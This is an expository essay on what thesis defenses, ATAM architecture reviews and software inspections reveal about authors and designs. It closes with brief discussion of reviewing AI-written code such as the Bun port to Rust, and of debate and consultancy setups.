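# Thesis defenses and design reviews as tests of whether an author understands the whole work, and whether they could test AI authors

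## What thesis defenses and design reviews ask of an author

A thesis defense is the oral examination of a doctoral candidate on a submitted thesis. In Britain it is called a viva, short for *viva voce*. A design review is a formal meeting at which designers present a design and answer questions before work continues. An architecture review is a design review of a software system's overall structure, and in many organizations a standing board holds it. In all of these meetings, the author of a large piece of work faces people who did not make it. The artifact is the work under examination, whether a thesis, a design, a codebase or a plan.

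Universities hold thesis defenses and engineering organizations hold design reviews for several reasons, some of them ceremonial. One practical reason is that a long work can be good page by page and still fail as a whole, and the author is the person who should know whether the pages fit together.

### Who asks the questions, and what they can decide

Two examiners conduct a Cambridge viva, normally one from the university and one from outside, and the candidate's supervisor may not attend. The examiners have read the thesis, and the candidate may bring an unmarked printed copy. The viva usually lasts between 90 minutes and three hours, after which the examiners recommend an outcome. The University of Cambridge's *The oral examination (viva)* lists seven, ranging from approval without correction, through resubmission or a lesser degree, to failure.

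Defenses work differently in other countries. Lantsoght (2022), in *Doctoral defence formats*, compared 26 countries, 24 of which have an oral defense. Where the committee accepts the thesis before the defense, as in the Netherlands, the defense is a formality. Where the committee judges the thesis at the defense, as in Britain, the verdict depends partly on the candidate's performance, and some universities reserve the right to fail a candidate on it. How often performance changes the verdict is a separate question. Time limits also affect the questions, since a committee member with time for only one tends to ask something broad.

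An author's colleagues carry out architecture reviews. *Architecture and Production Readiness Reviews in Practice* (Cusick, 2013) describes these reviews at the corporate legal services arm of Wolters Kluwer, an information company. The core reviewers are senior architects who have each served as architect on at least two projects, and specialists join them as needed. They read the author's description of the proposed solution before the meeting. At the meeting, the author walks through it and the reviewers ask questions, mostly from a checklist. The author often leaves with a list of things to fix. A later review, held just before release, is more binding because a project that does not pass cannot go into production.

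The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM) is a heavier procedure that brings together three to five evaluators from outside the project, the project's decision makers, and about twelve to fifteen people with a stake in the system, such as testers, maintainers and users. The textbook section *Participants in the ATAM* calls the architect's willing participation "a cardinal rule".

Standing boards differ in how much they can decide. The Open Group's *Architecture Governance* has a board control the review process and make a recommendation, but leaves the decision to the system's stakeholders. The University of Ottawa's *Architecture Review Board* makes decisions on large digital projects and approves exceptions to the university's strategy. Less formal review is also common, and respondents to the survey in *Software Architecture Review* (2009) mostly evaluated architectures based on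 experience and rarely used reviewers from outside the project.

Spaceflight design reviews are among the more formal. NASA's *Standing Review Board Handbook* (2023) describes a board whose members come from outside the project's management chain and are screened for conflicts of interest. They get access to the project's cost, schedule and risk data 100 days before the main review, with formal deliveries at 60 and 20 days. *NPR 7123.1D*, NASA's systems engineering requirements, requires engineers to bring a preliminary design and plans for integrating and testing the parts to the preliminary design review, and the detailed design to the critical design review. The board only advises, and a separate Decision Authority decides whether the project moves into its next phase.

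Whether reviewers actually read what they receive is less certain. Parnas and Weiss (1985), in *Active Design Reviews*, gave an unflattering picture of the conventional software design review of their day. A massive quantity of documentation reached the reviewers three or four weeks ahead. Many of them were administrators with no training in software development, and they read as much as they could, which was often very little. The designers then gave what amounted to a tutorial. (Parnas and Weiss preferred to have the designers put written questions to the reviewers.)

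### A flaw that no single part shows

Parnas and Weiss also give a small example of what a reviewer looks for. If two statements in a design make different assumptions about which direction of an angle is positive, the design will not work.

Suppose a target module in an aircraft's software reports a target's angle from the nose, counting angles to the right as positive. A camera module turns a camera to whatever angle it receives, but counts angles to the left as positive. Each module matches its own description and passes its own tests. When the two are connected, a target 30 degrees to the right makes the camera turn 30 degrees to the left, 60 degrees away from the target. For small angles the error is twice the angle, so it vanishes when the target is dead ahead, and a quick trial with a target there would not reveal it.

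A global flaw is a fault in how the parts of a work fit together, which no part shows when read alone. For example, an economics thesis might define a recession one way in the second chapter and count recessions another way in the fifth, even though each chapter is sound by itself.

Reviewers should look at the interface between the modules, which Parnas and Weiss define as the set of assumptions that the programmers of one module make about the behavior of the other. People often leave these assumptions unwritten. If a reviewer asks whether the angle conventions are consistent, careful and careless designers alike will say yes, since nobody builds in an inconsistency on purpose. Cusick's checklist has a question of the same kind, "Does the design have conceptual integrity?", and an architect is unlikely to answer no.

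A better question would ask which way the camera turns when the target module hands over the number 30, and which sentence in each module's description specifies this. The designer then has to produce two sentences, and anyone who compares them can see the conflict. Parnas and Weiss worded their questionnaires the same way. They asked which assumptions show that a function can work as described, because a reviewer asked only whether such an assumption exists can say yes without having read the document.

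### What a good answer is evidence of

If the designer answers well, that might show that the designer made the work, that the designer understands it, or that the work is sound. People easily confuse these three conclusions, but one can easily be true without the others.

Aberystwyth University's *Oral Examination* lists three purposes for the viva, the first of which is to assure the examiners that the thesis is the candidate's own. Lantsoght points out that committee members who have worked with a candidate during the doctorate can settle this along the way, while examiners who first meet the candidate at the defense have to settle it there.

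The computer scientist Peter Naur gave the fullest account of understanding in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that a programmer who understands a program has a "theory" of it, and can therefore explain how each part relates to the real-world matters it handles, justify why each part is as it is, and respond constructively when somebody wants the program changed.

Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. One group had written it and a second group wanted to extend it. The second group had the annotated code and extensive written discussion of the design, and could ask the first group for advice. In several major cases, it still proposed additions that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity, and ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length. The first group immediately saw the problems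 and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure. Naur concluded that the first group had a deeper understanding of the compiler that the documents could not convey.

This is an anecdote, and Naur told it to support his own argument. Jimmy Miller's essay, which takes Naur's side, quotes a critic who believed that better documentation could give maintainers everything they need to know. If the critic is right, a patient reader with good documents could learn whatever the author knows, and questioning the author would only save time.

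Whether the work is sound is another separate question. The designer of the camera software may sincerely say that both modules count to the right, because she wrote both and remembers what she intended, but the camera still turns the wrong way. Or she may say at once that the camera will turn left and that this is a bug, in which case she understands the design very well even though it is broken. A candidate who bought a good thesis has sound work that he did not write, and he may even understand it if he has studied it hard enough.

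How much it matters that the author wrote and understands the work depends on what the questioner has to decide. A university confers a degree on a person, so it has good reason to care about authorship and understanding for their own sake. A space agency has to launch the artifact, so its reason to care about them is mainly that they help show whether the artifact will work.

### Kinds of question

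Questions also differ in how far anyone can check the answers. The camera design can serve again.

| What the question is about | Example | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is in the work | Which direction does the camera module count as positive? | Read the module |
| Why the author made a choice | Why count to the left? | Compare with notes from the time, if any exist |
| What happens if something changes | What else must change if the camera faces backward? | Trace the change through the design, or make it and run the result |
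| How two parts interact | The target module hands over 30. Which way does the camera turn? | Read both modules side by side, or run them together |
| What the author left out | What does the camera do when there is no target? | Search for the missing case, then judge from outside knowledge whether it matters |

Questions about content are the easiest to check and the least informative, since anyone who has read the work recently can answer them. Questions about the author's reasons are among the hardest to check and the most informative. Reviewers value them, and NASA lists validating the trade-offs that designers explored as one purpose of a technical review. But a reason the author invented on the spot can sound exactly like the real one, and the work itself seldom shows which it was. A reviewer can check whether the reason is a good one, but that says more about the design than about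 its author.

Questions about change give reviewers more to check. Architecture reviewers often pose them as scenarios, which are concrete events or changes, and the designers must trace how the design would respond. Parnas and Weiss mention a design that assumes exactly two sources of altitude information. If a reviewer asks what happens when the aircraft gets another altimeter, the designer has to name the places where the design depends on there being two. The reviewer can then check each step of the answer against the documents.

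Thesis examiners also ask questions about interaction, which are the ones that target global flaws. Aberystwyth University tells its examiners to have candidates explain early on what the thesis is meant to achieve and, if that differs in a major way from what the thesis contains, to explore why. It also wants candidates to have a chance to explain any apparent neglect of important materials or relevant methods.

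That last instruction concerns omissions, which are hard to review because there is no passage in the text to point to. In the flight software that Parnas and Weiss worked on, one function reports whether the system is currently in a given mode, and the documentation lists the assumption that changes of mode are instantaneous. Parnas and Weiss write that if the designers had omitted that line, a reviewer should ask what the function means when the system is halfway between two modes, a case the reviewer would have to think of unprompted.

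Examiners rarely stop at one question. Each answer commits the author to a claim, and later questions test it. If a designer says that the camera turns right, an examiner can then ask them to find the line of code that turns it.

### Why AI authors raise the question now

Thesis defenses and design reviews developed around authors who had spent months or years on their work, and around work that took much longer to write than to read. AI systems have changed both conditions. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Sumner describes how he moved Bun, a popular set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the AI model Claude. The original code had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. Up to 64 instances of Claude, working at once under one engineer's supervision, ported it in 11 days,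 at a peak rate of about 1,300 lines a minute. The change added more than a million lines. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

Nobody can read a million lines of code closely in 11 days. Sumner read a lot of it himself, but he relied mainly on a test suite with over a million checks and on other instances of Claude, which looked for faults in each change without seeing the reasoning of the instance that wrote it. He describes no step like a thesis defense, and it isn't obvious whom he would have examined, because no single instance wrote all the code.

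The port introduced 19 known regressions, and the team has fixed them all. One closely resembles the angle example. Bun marks colored text with short tags, and prints some package names as links that end in a backslash. The old code processed the tags before inserting the link, but the new code processed them afterward. The link and the tag were each well formed, but the new code misread the tag because it came directly after the backslash, so a package called oxfmt appeared on screen as "oxfmtr".

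Bun was an easy case in one respect, because the port kept the old design almost file by file and the people who understood the original could still explain why it was designed that way. When an AI system writes a new codebase, report or plan from scratch, there may be no such person, and the obvious alternative is to ask the system itself. Researchers have studied how useful such questioning is with two experimental setups. In both, a judge, either a person or a weaker model, must reach a verdict on an AI's work or claim.

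In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers before the judge. Each has an incentive to expose the other's errors, which helps the judge find them. In consultancy, one AI argues for an answer the experimenters assigned it, and the judge questions the AI before deciding. Consultancy is more like a thesis defense, because the assigned answer may be wrong and no opponent is there to object.

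## The case for questioning the designers: software architecture reviews

Software architects have been answering questions about unfinished designs for decades, and their reviews are the best argument that questioning an author reveals things the documents omit. Part of the argument comes from psychology. People tend to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it, so a designer can be missing a piece without knowing it. The rest comes from engineering practice, mainly reviews in which designers trace scenarios through their designs.

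### What explaining does to confidence

The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their experiment. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood how 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, work. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain.

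The drop was larger for mechanisms than for movie plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain it. Researchers have also found the illusion in experts, which matters because architects are experts.

Explaining something seems to make people less confident that they understand it, while writing down what they know about it does not. Zeveney and Marsh (2016), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field*, had 100 people rate their understanding of eight mental disorders. Half then explained each disorder, and their average rating fell from 2.98 to 2.31. The other half listed as many characteristics of each disorder as they could, and their average hardly changed, from 2.97 to 3.02. Many design documents are more like these lists than like explanations. They name the components and describe what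 each one does, and an author could presumably write a long one and still feel as confident as before.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that the overconfidence may arise because people mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts interact. A designer who knows what every module is for could make the same mistake about a whole system.

The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people mistake what they could easily get from a search engine or an AI for their own knowledge, and predicts that this illusion will grow as access gets easier. An engineer who presents a design that an AI drafted might therefore feel well prepared but know rather little about it.

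There are reasons to be cautious about these experiments. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* discusses one rival explanation, regression to the mean, in which people who first give an extreme rating tend to give a more ordinary one when asked again. But Zeveney and Marsh's listers started from the same average as the explainers, also rated themselves twice, and showed no drop, so regression can't fully explain the drop among the explainers.

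Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people who had tried to explain how a zipper works also reported knowing less about how snow forms. Wilson likewise found that her participants' ratings fell even more for devices they had not explained than for those they had, and that some of the effect lasted a week. Trying to explain a zipper teaches people nothing about snow, so the attempt may lower their confidence in general. If so, a designer could leave a review humbler without having found any flaws.

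Participants in the standard experiment wrote their explanations alone, so the experiments are a reason to make designers explain things, but they don't show that anyone else has to be present. If a questioner adds something, it is probably by choosing what the designer must explain.

### How an ATAM evaluation works

ATAM, the heavier kind of architecture review described earlier, leaves much of that choice to people other than the designer. It comes from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a Carnegie Mellon University research center sponsored by the US Department of Defense. The evaluators look for design decisions that endanger some quality of the system, such as its performance, security, availability (the fraction of time it is working) or how easy it is to modify. They don't try to predict exact figures, since it is usually too early for that. In the SEI's early experience, an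 evaluation took three days of meetings and 10 to 40 person-days of the project team's time, on projects of 10 to 200 person-years.

The evaluators start by finding out what the system is for. They record the business goals and the constraints on the design, and decide whether there is enough of an architecture to evaluate. *A Case Study in Applying the ATAM* describes an evaluation from 2000 of the NASA system that processes and archives data from Earth-observing satellites. The system already took in hundreds of gigabytes a day, and the project manager wanted to know whether it could handle the load as more satellites joined.

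Evaluators also ask for the architecture documentation, though the chapter advises them not to expect much unless the client is unusually mature. If the documentation is poor or missing, the evaluation can still rely on the architect's account, provided the architect can speak with authority about the design decisions. The evaluators then have to report the missing documentation as a serious risk.

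The architect presents the design, and the people with a stake in the system take turns proposing scenarios. Nobody criticizes the proposals at this point. The evaluators use standard questions about each quality to check the list of scenarios for gaps. Some of these questions are unexpected, such as which functions do *not* need to be fast and what would happen if they became extremely slow.

One day allows time for only 10 to 15 scenarios, so the stakeholders vote on which to cover. Each gets about 30% as many votes as there are scenarios and can distribute them freely.

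The architect then traces each of the top scenarios through the design. If the system can already handle the event, the architect follows it from component to component. Otherwise, the architect names every component and connection that would have to change. The evaluators use the answers to build simple models and vary the models' inputs to see which ones matter.

A sensitivity point is a feature of the design that strongly affects some measurable quality. For example, the length of a queue is a sensitivity point if the system's response time depends heavily on it. A tradeoff point is a feature that strongly affects two or more qualities, so a change meant to improve one can harm another. The evaluators record both kinds of point, along with the risks they found, and recommend what to do next. If the designers then change the architecture, the process may start again.

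### A battlefield control system

For example, the SEI evaluated a system that Army battalions were to use to direct troops in real time. A contractor was building it to government requirements. The SEI's account alters some details to protect the customer and the contractor, but not the architectural issues. The commander's computer acted as a server for up to 25 soldiers' computers. They exchanged encrypted messages over a 9,600-bit-per-second radio link, and only one computer could transmit at a time.

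The contractor brought two pages of diagrams, which did not correspond to the software in any rigorous way. The evaluators sent back a list of questions. In one, they asked how the design handled redundancy and one component taking over from another, and how the data would stay consistent when that happened. The contractor answered many of the questions before the next meeting and produced much better documentation in the process.

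At that meeting the stakeholders proposed 40 scenarios, and each stakeholder had 12 votes to cast on them. In one scenario, a soldier's computer has to take over as the commander's.

The design did provide for this by naming one soldier's computer in advance as the backup. The commander's computer kept the backup up to date by exchanging acknowledged messages with it. If the commander's computer failed, people would find out by talking to each other, and the backup would take over. But the design had no way to appoint another backup after that, so two well-aimed hits, or two hardware failures in the wrong places, would disable the whole system.

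The evaluators wrote the availability of the system as

Q_A = g(λ_C, μ_C, μ_B)

where λ_C is the rate at which the commander's computer fails, μ_C is the rate at which the backup can replace it, and μ_B is the rate at which a new backup can become ready. In the existing design μ_B was zero.

An obvious remedy is to add more backups. Some could acknowledge every update and ask for anything they missed, which would keep them fully synchronized. Others could just listen, and catch up on missing data if they ever had to take command. Availability, Q_A = g(n, m), improves with the number of acknowledging backups, n, and listening backups, m.

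The evaluators then worked out how long the radio link would take to turn a soldier's computer into the commander's.

| What the new commander's computer needs | Amount of data | Time on the radio link |
|---|---|---|
| Mission plans | 280,000 bits | 29 seconds |
| Updates to the environmental database | 66,000 bits | 7 seconds |
| Issued orders | 18,000 bits from each of 24 soldiers | 45 seconds |
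| Soldiers' locations and status | 12,000 bits from each of 24 soldiers | 30 seconds |
| Inventories | 42,000 bits from each of 24 soldiers | 105 seconds |
| Total | | 216 seconds |

For more than three and a half minutes, nobody else could use the radio. The requirements set no limit on this, so the evaluators applied the 300-second limit for system startup, which the design met. Doubling the number of missions from three to six would add 29 seconds, and the design would still pass.

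Another scenario raised the number of soldiers' computers from 25 to 35. The evaluators wrote that this would add about 90 seconds and break the limit. Their own message sizes imply an increase of 75 seconds, for a total of 291, which is just within the limit. Both changes together would bring the total to about 320 seconds, which is over the limit. The error suggests that reviewers' arithmetic needs checking too, though it hardly affects the main finding that the radio link was the bottleneck.

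More backups would load the same link. Keeping one backup up to date took about 1% of the link's capacity, before counting acknowledgments and repeated messages. One or two more would make little difference, but if every soldier's computer needed its own copy of the updates, the copies would take about a quarter of the capacity. Performance therefore also depended on n and m, along with other communication overhead (CO): Q_P = h(n, m, CO). The number of backups was a tradeoff point because adding more made the system harder to destroy but slower.

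Looking at several qualities together also exposed a worse problem. The commander's computer and its single backup exchanged far more data than any other pair of machines, so an enemy could identify and target them without decrypting anything. The encryption and the backup link each worked, so a reviewer who read about only one of them would have missed this flaw in the design as a whole. More backups would fix it by hiding the traffic pattern.

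The contractor had not known about any of this. None of its scenarios at the first meeting concerned performance or availability. It was worried about changes in message formats, with some reason, since almost half of the change scenarios the evaluators examined would have required modifying the same component. The requirements had been public for more than two years but set no availability target and no time limit for a new commander's computer to take over.

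A careful reader might have noticed that the requirements lacked an availability target. But the two pages of vague diagrams didn't show what would happen after a second failure, so somebody had to ask the people who knew the design. That is the best argument for questioning, though it depends on the documents being bad. If the contractor had written good ones from the start, a reader might have been able to find the same flaws by reading them.

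The SEI also developed the method and published the case to illustrate it. The evaluators offered the contractor three ways to add backups, but their account leaves out which one the contractor chose and whether the system then worked better.

### What 18 evaluations found

One success is weak evidence, but the SEI also studied 18 of its ATAM evaluations from 2000 to 2005. Bass, Nord and colleagues (2006) analyzed the final reports in *Risk Themes Discovered Through Architecture Evaluations*. Fourteen of the systems were for the US government, including 12 for the Department of Defense, and four were commercial. The reports contained 99 risk themes, which are summaries of related risks the evaluators found.

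Bass and colleagues classed 57 of the themes as risks of omission, where the designers had not made some decision or looked into some question. Another 25 were risks of commission, where the designers had made a decision that could cause trouble. In one, the architects had picked an operating system without a feature they needed, so the developers would have to build it themselves, with some loss of speed. The other 17 themes fit neither class or were too vague to place. Two people sorted the themes independently and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

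Boeing sorted the 28 risk themes from its own ATAM evaluations by the same rules and found 16 omissions, 11 commissions and one that was neither. Omissions outnumbered commissions in both sets, but by a smaller margin at Boeing.

The themes also fell into 15 subject categories, and a theme could belong to more than one. The category closest to global flaws, "Big Picture", covers problems that come from having no view of the whole system. For example, a team might design the applications and their underlying infrastructure separately and pay too little attention to how they interact. Four other categories each came up in more than half of the evaluations: performance, requirements, unrecognized needs, and the organization's lack of awareness of the work the architecture would involve.

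These numbers fit the idea that questioning finds what is missing, though an omission here means something the designers did not do or decide, such as modeling the system's performance, and not necessarily something they knew but failed to write down. The evaluators mostly seem to have found gaps in the designers' thinking, which is arguably more useful than finding gaps in the documents. Many of the designers' answers must have been that they hadn't considered the question.

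The count also doesn't show that a meeting was necessary. Nobody gave the same designs to experts who could only read the documents, so nobody knows how many of the 57 omissions such readers would have caught. Bass and colleagues suggest that performance risks were so common partly because the evaluation teams often included performance experts, who tended to look for problems in their own field. And the systems weren't a random sample, since somebody had judged each one worth the cost of an evaluation.

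Bass and colleagues expected that systems with performance as a stated goal might have either more performance risks or fewer, but they found no relation. Eight of the 10 systems with that goal had performance risks, as did five of the eight without it. The researchers also found no sign that systems of the same type, such as avionics, shared the same risks. If that holds up, reviewers can't safely choose their questions based on the type of system alone, which favors scenarios written for the specific system. But 18 evaluations are too few to rule out a moderate relation, and no type of system had more than four.

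A review can also find a risk that nobody acts on. Bass and colleagues compared their categories with a published list of reasons that software projects fail and found a lot of overlap, which they took as a sign that ATAM evaluations catch real causes of failure early. But they noted that many of the failed projects had already received plenty of negative reviews.

### What AT&T's managers reported

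AT&T had the longest record of architecture reviews. *Recommended Best Industrial Practice for Software Architecture Evaluation* (Abowd, Bass and colleagues, 1997) reports what practitioners said at two SEI workshops in 1995 and 1996. By then, AT&T had carried out about 300 full-scale reviews on projects of at least 700 staff days. Project managers estimated that a review took 70 staff days on average, and reported that the reviews had cut their projects' costs by an average of 10% over eight years.

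Together these figures imply that on a project of 700 staff days, a review saves as much staff time as it takes, because 10% of 700 is 70. On a project of 7,000 staff days, it would save ten times as much as it takes.

The 10% figure is the weak part because it is what managers believed they had saved, and no manager can see how the same project would have gone without the review. A manager who has just spent 70 staff days on a review also has a reason to think it was worthwhile. If the true saving were 3%, only projects of more than about 2,300 staff days would break even. The figure could also be too low, if a few reviews prevented disasters that the managers never learned about, and there is no way to tell without a comparison group.

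The workshops also produced anecdotes. One evaluation found that a retail system would fail to handle peak orders however much hardware the company bought. A team that had no architecture review planned to rewrite a customer accounting system in two years. Seven years later it had built the system three times and still had not met its performance goals. Another project without a review spent $20 million before it was canceled. The SEI invited participants because of their experience with architecture evaluation or their commitment to it, so one would expect them to tell stories like these rather than stories about projects that skipped the review and went fine.

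Several consultants added that more than 80% of their business came from repeat customers, which at least suggests that clients thought they were getting some value.

### Questions and measurements

Abowd and colleagues divide evaluation methods into questioning and measuring techniques. Reviewers use questioning techniques to decide what to ask about a design. These include scenarios written for one system, checklists based on experience with similar systems, and general questionnaires for any system. Measuring techniques produce numbers, for instance from a simulation, a prototype or a count of each component's connections.

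Reviewers can ask about any quality they care about, but asking doesn't give them a way to find the answer. Measurement can settle a question, though Abowd and colleagues had only seen people use it for performance and ease of modification. Measurements also depend on assumptions, such as how heavily people will use the system, and somebody has to ask whether those are right, so the two methods work best together. For example, if an architect says a design is fast enough and a reviewer asks for evidence, a simulation result is a good reply.

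The most striking workshop anecdote is about a system for electronic funds transfer. An early analysis showed that it could move $50 billion a night, half of what its owners wanted. Abowd and colleagues credit only "early analysis" for this finding, so questioning the designers may have played no part in it. An engineer might have calculated the same figure from the design documents without talking to anyone.

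A less dramatic anecdote from the same workshops is better evidence for questioning designers. One system had to update its data every three minutes, which would have taken twenty large and expensive processors. The review led people to reconsider the requirement, which turned out to be ill-conceived, and updating every four minutes gave an acceptable system at an acceptable cost. An engineer could calculate the cost of meeting the original requirement, but no measurement of the design could show whether anybody needed updates that often.

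The battlefield case used both. The stakeholders raised the failure of the commander's computer in a scenario, the contractor gave the message sizes in its answers, and the remaining analysis was arithmetic.

### How much the questioning itself contributes

The SEI and AT&T figures for architecture reviews cover only what reviewers found or what managers thought they saved. Nobody in these studies counted the flaws that the reviews missed, which would have meant following each system into service and recording what went wrong. Researchers on software inspections have measured what share of the faults found came from the meeting rather than from reviewers' reading, and accident investigators have looked back at what reviews of spacecraft and aircraft failed to catch.

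Lighter reviews may find much less. At the Wolters Kluwer unit described earlier, Cusick reports that six architecture reviews in the first half of 2012 raised few technical issues. The designs may have been good, but Cusick gives some reason to suspect that the reviews were too shallow. The architects had usually spent weeks or months on a problem, and the reviewers sometimes had an hour, which he writes made it nearly impossible for them to catch up.

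Even so, some of the unit's reviews were clearly useful. In one, an architect planned to build custom software for moving data between systems, and a reviewer pointed out that a product the company already had could do it. The reviewer needed to know something the architect didn't and have a chance to say so, but didn't really need to ask a probing question.

Most organizations' reviews seem closer to Cusick's than to the SEI's. In the survey he summarizes in *Software Architecture Review*, 56% of respondents described their review practices as informal, and only 5% used models. The evidence for ATAM therefore concerns a kind of review that few designers face.

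Abowd and colleagues point out that a coming review forces a team to write its architecture down, and that developers often turn out to have misunderstood the assumptions behind one another's components. Many of these misunderstandings surface during the preparation, before anyone has questioned the designers. They are the kind of fault that produces global flaws, like the two modules that measured angles in opposite directions.

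Abowd and colleagues therefore recommend giving designers the checklist in advance, ideally when the project begins. Designers will then shape their designs to do well on it, which is what Abowd and colleagues want, as long as the checklist covers what matters to the organization. Organizations with regular reviews also reported anecdotally that the designs submitted for review improved over time.

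If so, part of a review's value comes from expecting questions, and an organization might get some of that value by having designers write out answers they never present. The psychological experiments are consistent with this, since explaining things on paper made participants less confident. But a team that prepares alone has to think of the right questions itself. When the battlefield contractor chose its own scenarios, it didn't include one in which the commander's computer failed.

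## The case for careful reading over meetings: software inspections

Some software researchers concluded that reviewers find most faults while reading on their own before the meeting, and that the meeting mainly collects the faults they have already found. Their evidence is better than the evidence for architecture reviews in one respect, because they counted faults and, in a few experiments, compared teams that met with teams that didn't.

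### Making the reviewers answer

Parnas and Weiss blamed the failures of conventional reviews on how organizations ran them. Implementation details hid the important structural decisions, and most reviewers didn't know all of the design's goals and constraints. Every reviewer was responsible for the whole design, so nobody examined any part of it closely, and specialists in one aspect had to judge the entire system. Large meetings also made it hard to pursue a detailed point.

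The designers waited for the reviewers to raise problems. A reviewer who was intimidated, or had only a vague idea of the design's goals, could avoid embarrassment by saying nothing, which would have looked much like approval to the designers.

Parnas and Weiss instead proposed the active design review, which reverses the roles by having the designers write questions that the reviewers can answer only by using the document. They developed the method on flight software for the Navy's A-7E aircraft, and their main example is the part that deals with the aircraft's devices.

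The designers start by making the design easier to check. For each module, they list the assumptions they expect never to change and, in a separate list, the kinds of misuse they assume will not happen. Both lists deliberately repeat information from the descriptions of the module's functions, because a disagreement between the two accounts points to a fault.

Parnas and Weiss then divide the review into several narrow ones. For the device modules, one group of reviewers checked whether each assumption would hold for any device likely to replace the current one. Others checked whether the lists of assumptions included everything other programs needed, whether the assumptions agreed with the functions, and whether programs could do their jobs using only those functions. Before choosing reviewers, the designers wrote down what kind of person each review needed. The experts who checked the assumptions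 about replacement devices did not have to be programmers. For the consistency check, Parnas and Weiss wanted programmers with good logical minds, and thought it might even help if they knew little about the device. Such a reader presumably can't fill gaps in the document from memory.

The review has three stages. The designers give a brief overview and assign sections. The reviewers then fill in their questionnaires, and can consult the designers as they work. Finally, the designers read the answers and meet the reviewers individually or in small groups, and may ask them to defend their answers. The discussion continues until both sides understand the issues, even if they still disagree. A few other people review the design as a whole, in case the designers forgot to ask something.

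One question in the consistency review is "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" For the function that reports whether the system is in a given mode, the reviewer has to find the assumption that the module can always determine this, and the designers can check whether it is the right one. Because the question begins with "which", a reviewer can't answer it with a lazy "yes". If the reviewer can't name an assumption, either the list of assumptions has a gap or the function will not work on some replacement device.

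Under this method the reviewers face something closer to a thesis defense than the designers do. Parnas and Weiss wrote that they found "many more errors" than a conventional review would have, but gave no numbers. They dropped the large meeting but kept the conversations between reviewers and designers, so their experience supports making reviewers read but doesn't show that reading is enough.

### Counting what meetings find

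Other researchers did produce numbers, mostly by studying inspections. An inspection is a procedure in which reviewers read an artifact for faults, usually alone first and then in a meeting. The meeting gain rate measures what the meeting added:

meeting gain rate = faults first found at the meeting ÷ all faults found in the inspection

If an inspection finds 20 faults and the reviewers had already found 19 of them by reading, the rate is 1/20, or 5%.

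In 1993, Lawrence Votta of AT&T reported an average of about 5% for design inspections there. Two papers he coauthored agree on that rate but disagree about how many inspections he studied. *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* (McCarthy, Porter and colleagues) gives 20, while *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) gives 50. Because Votta was a coauthor of both, it is hard to know which figure to trust.

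The 1997 paper is about a later project at the same company, part of which had by then become Lucent Technologies. The project's developers were writing a compiler for a telephone switching system, and their meetings seemed far more productive. In 1995, McCarthy and colleagues reported an average gain rate of 33% over more than 100 code inspections. In many meetings, reviewers found nothing new, but in some the rate was as high as 80%. The final average was 30% over 88 inspections, which involved 130 meetings because two teams inspected some of the code separately. The software engineer Watts Humphrey had earlier put the average gain rate at about 25%.

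Porter and colleagues suggest several reasons why Votta's rate was so much lower. He studied designs rather than code. Design inspections had larger teams, so more people had a chance to find each fault before the meeting. And reviewers may have read designs more carefully, since a fault in a design is likely to do more damage.

Another possible reason is that developers disagreed about what the reading was for. When McCarthy and colleagues re-examined the code inspections, they found that high gain rates were associated with particular developers. Some reviewers read to find faults and reported them to the author at the meeting. Others read to get to know the code and only started looking for faults at the meeting. The second group will have higher gain rates, even if they find fewer faults altogether.

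McCarthy and colleagues also used notes from 40% of the inspections to check whether discussion had produced the gains. Only 30% of the faults first found at meetings came out of a visible group discussion. Reviewers may have found many of the others because they were looking at the code a second time. The researchers admit that this test is crude, since something a reviewer hears early in a meeting could help them find a fault much later.

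The gain rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a meeting is worth holding, since it would be 100% if nobody read the document beforehand. An organization needs to know what its reviewers would have found if they had spent the same time differently. Inspections also take considerable time. A typical release of Lucent's switching software could require about 1,500 inspections, each with four or more people. On the compiler project, the median wait from requesting an inspection to finishing the meeting was about ten working days.

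### Replacing the meeting with more reading

McCarthy and colleagues tested this directly in 1995 with 21 graduate students in teams of three. The students inspected two requirements documents, which describe what a piece of software must do. One, for a system that monitors the water level in a steam plant, had 42 known faults in 24 pages. The other, for a car's cruise control, had 26 in 31 pages. All the faults had arisen naturally.

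Every team had two sessions of up to two and a half hours on each document. Under the first method, the students read only to prepare, without taking notes, and then met to look for faults together. Under the second, they looked for faults alone and then met. Under the third, they looked for faults alone in both sessions.

| Method | Faults found, water level | Faults found, cruise control | Overall average |
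|---|---|---|---|
| Read to prepare, then meet | 38% (1 team) | 15% (4 teams) | 19% |
| Read to find faults, then meet | 29% (1 team) | 23% (2 teams) | 23% |
| Read to find faults, then read again | 47% (4 teams) | 42% (1 team) | 46% |

The overall averages exaggerate the advantage of reading twice. Teams found a larger share of the faults in the water-level document, and four of the five inspections without a meeting were of that document. Four of the five inspections that used the first method were of the other, harder document. Reading twice still did best on each document separately, but half of the comparisons rest on a single team. Illness forced one team to drop out, leaving only 13 inspections, and McCarthy and colleagues said they needed more data before drawing definite conclusions.

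They later repeated the experiment with 27 professional developers. According to *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of slides on this research, the professionals also found the most faults when they read twice, and the two methods with meetings had indistinguishable results. Teams using the second and third methods did equally well in their first sessions, so the advantage of reading twice came from the second session.

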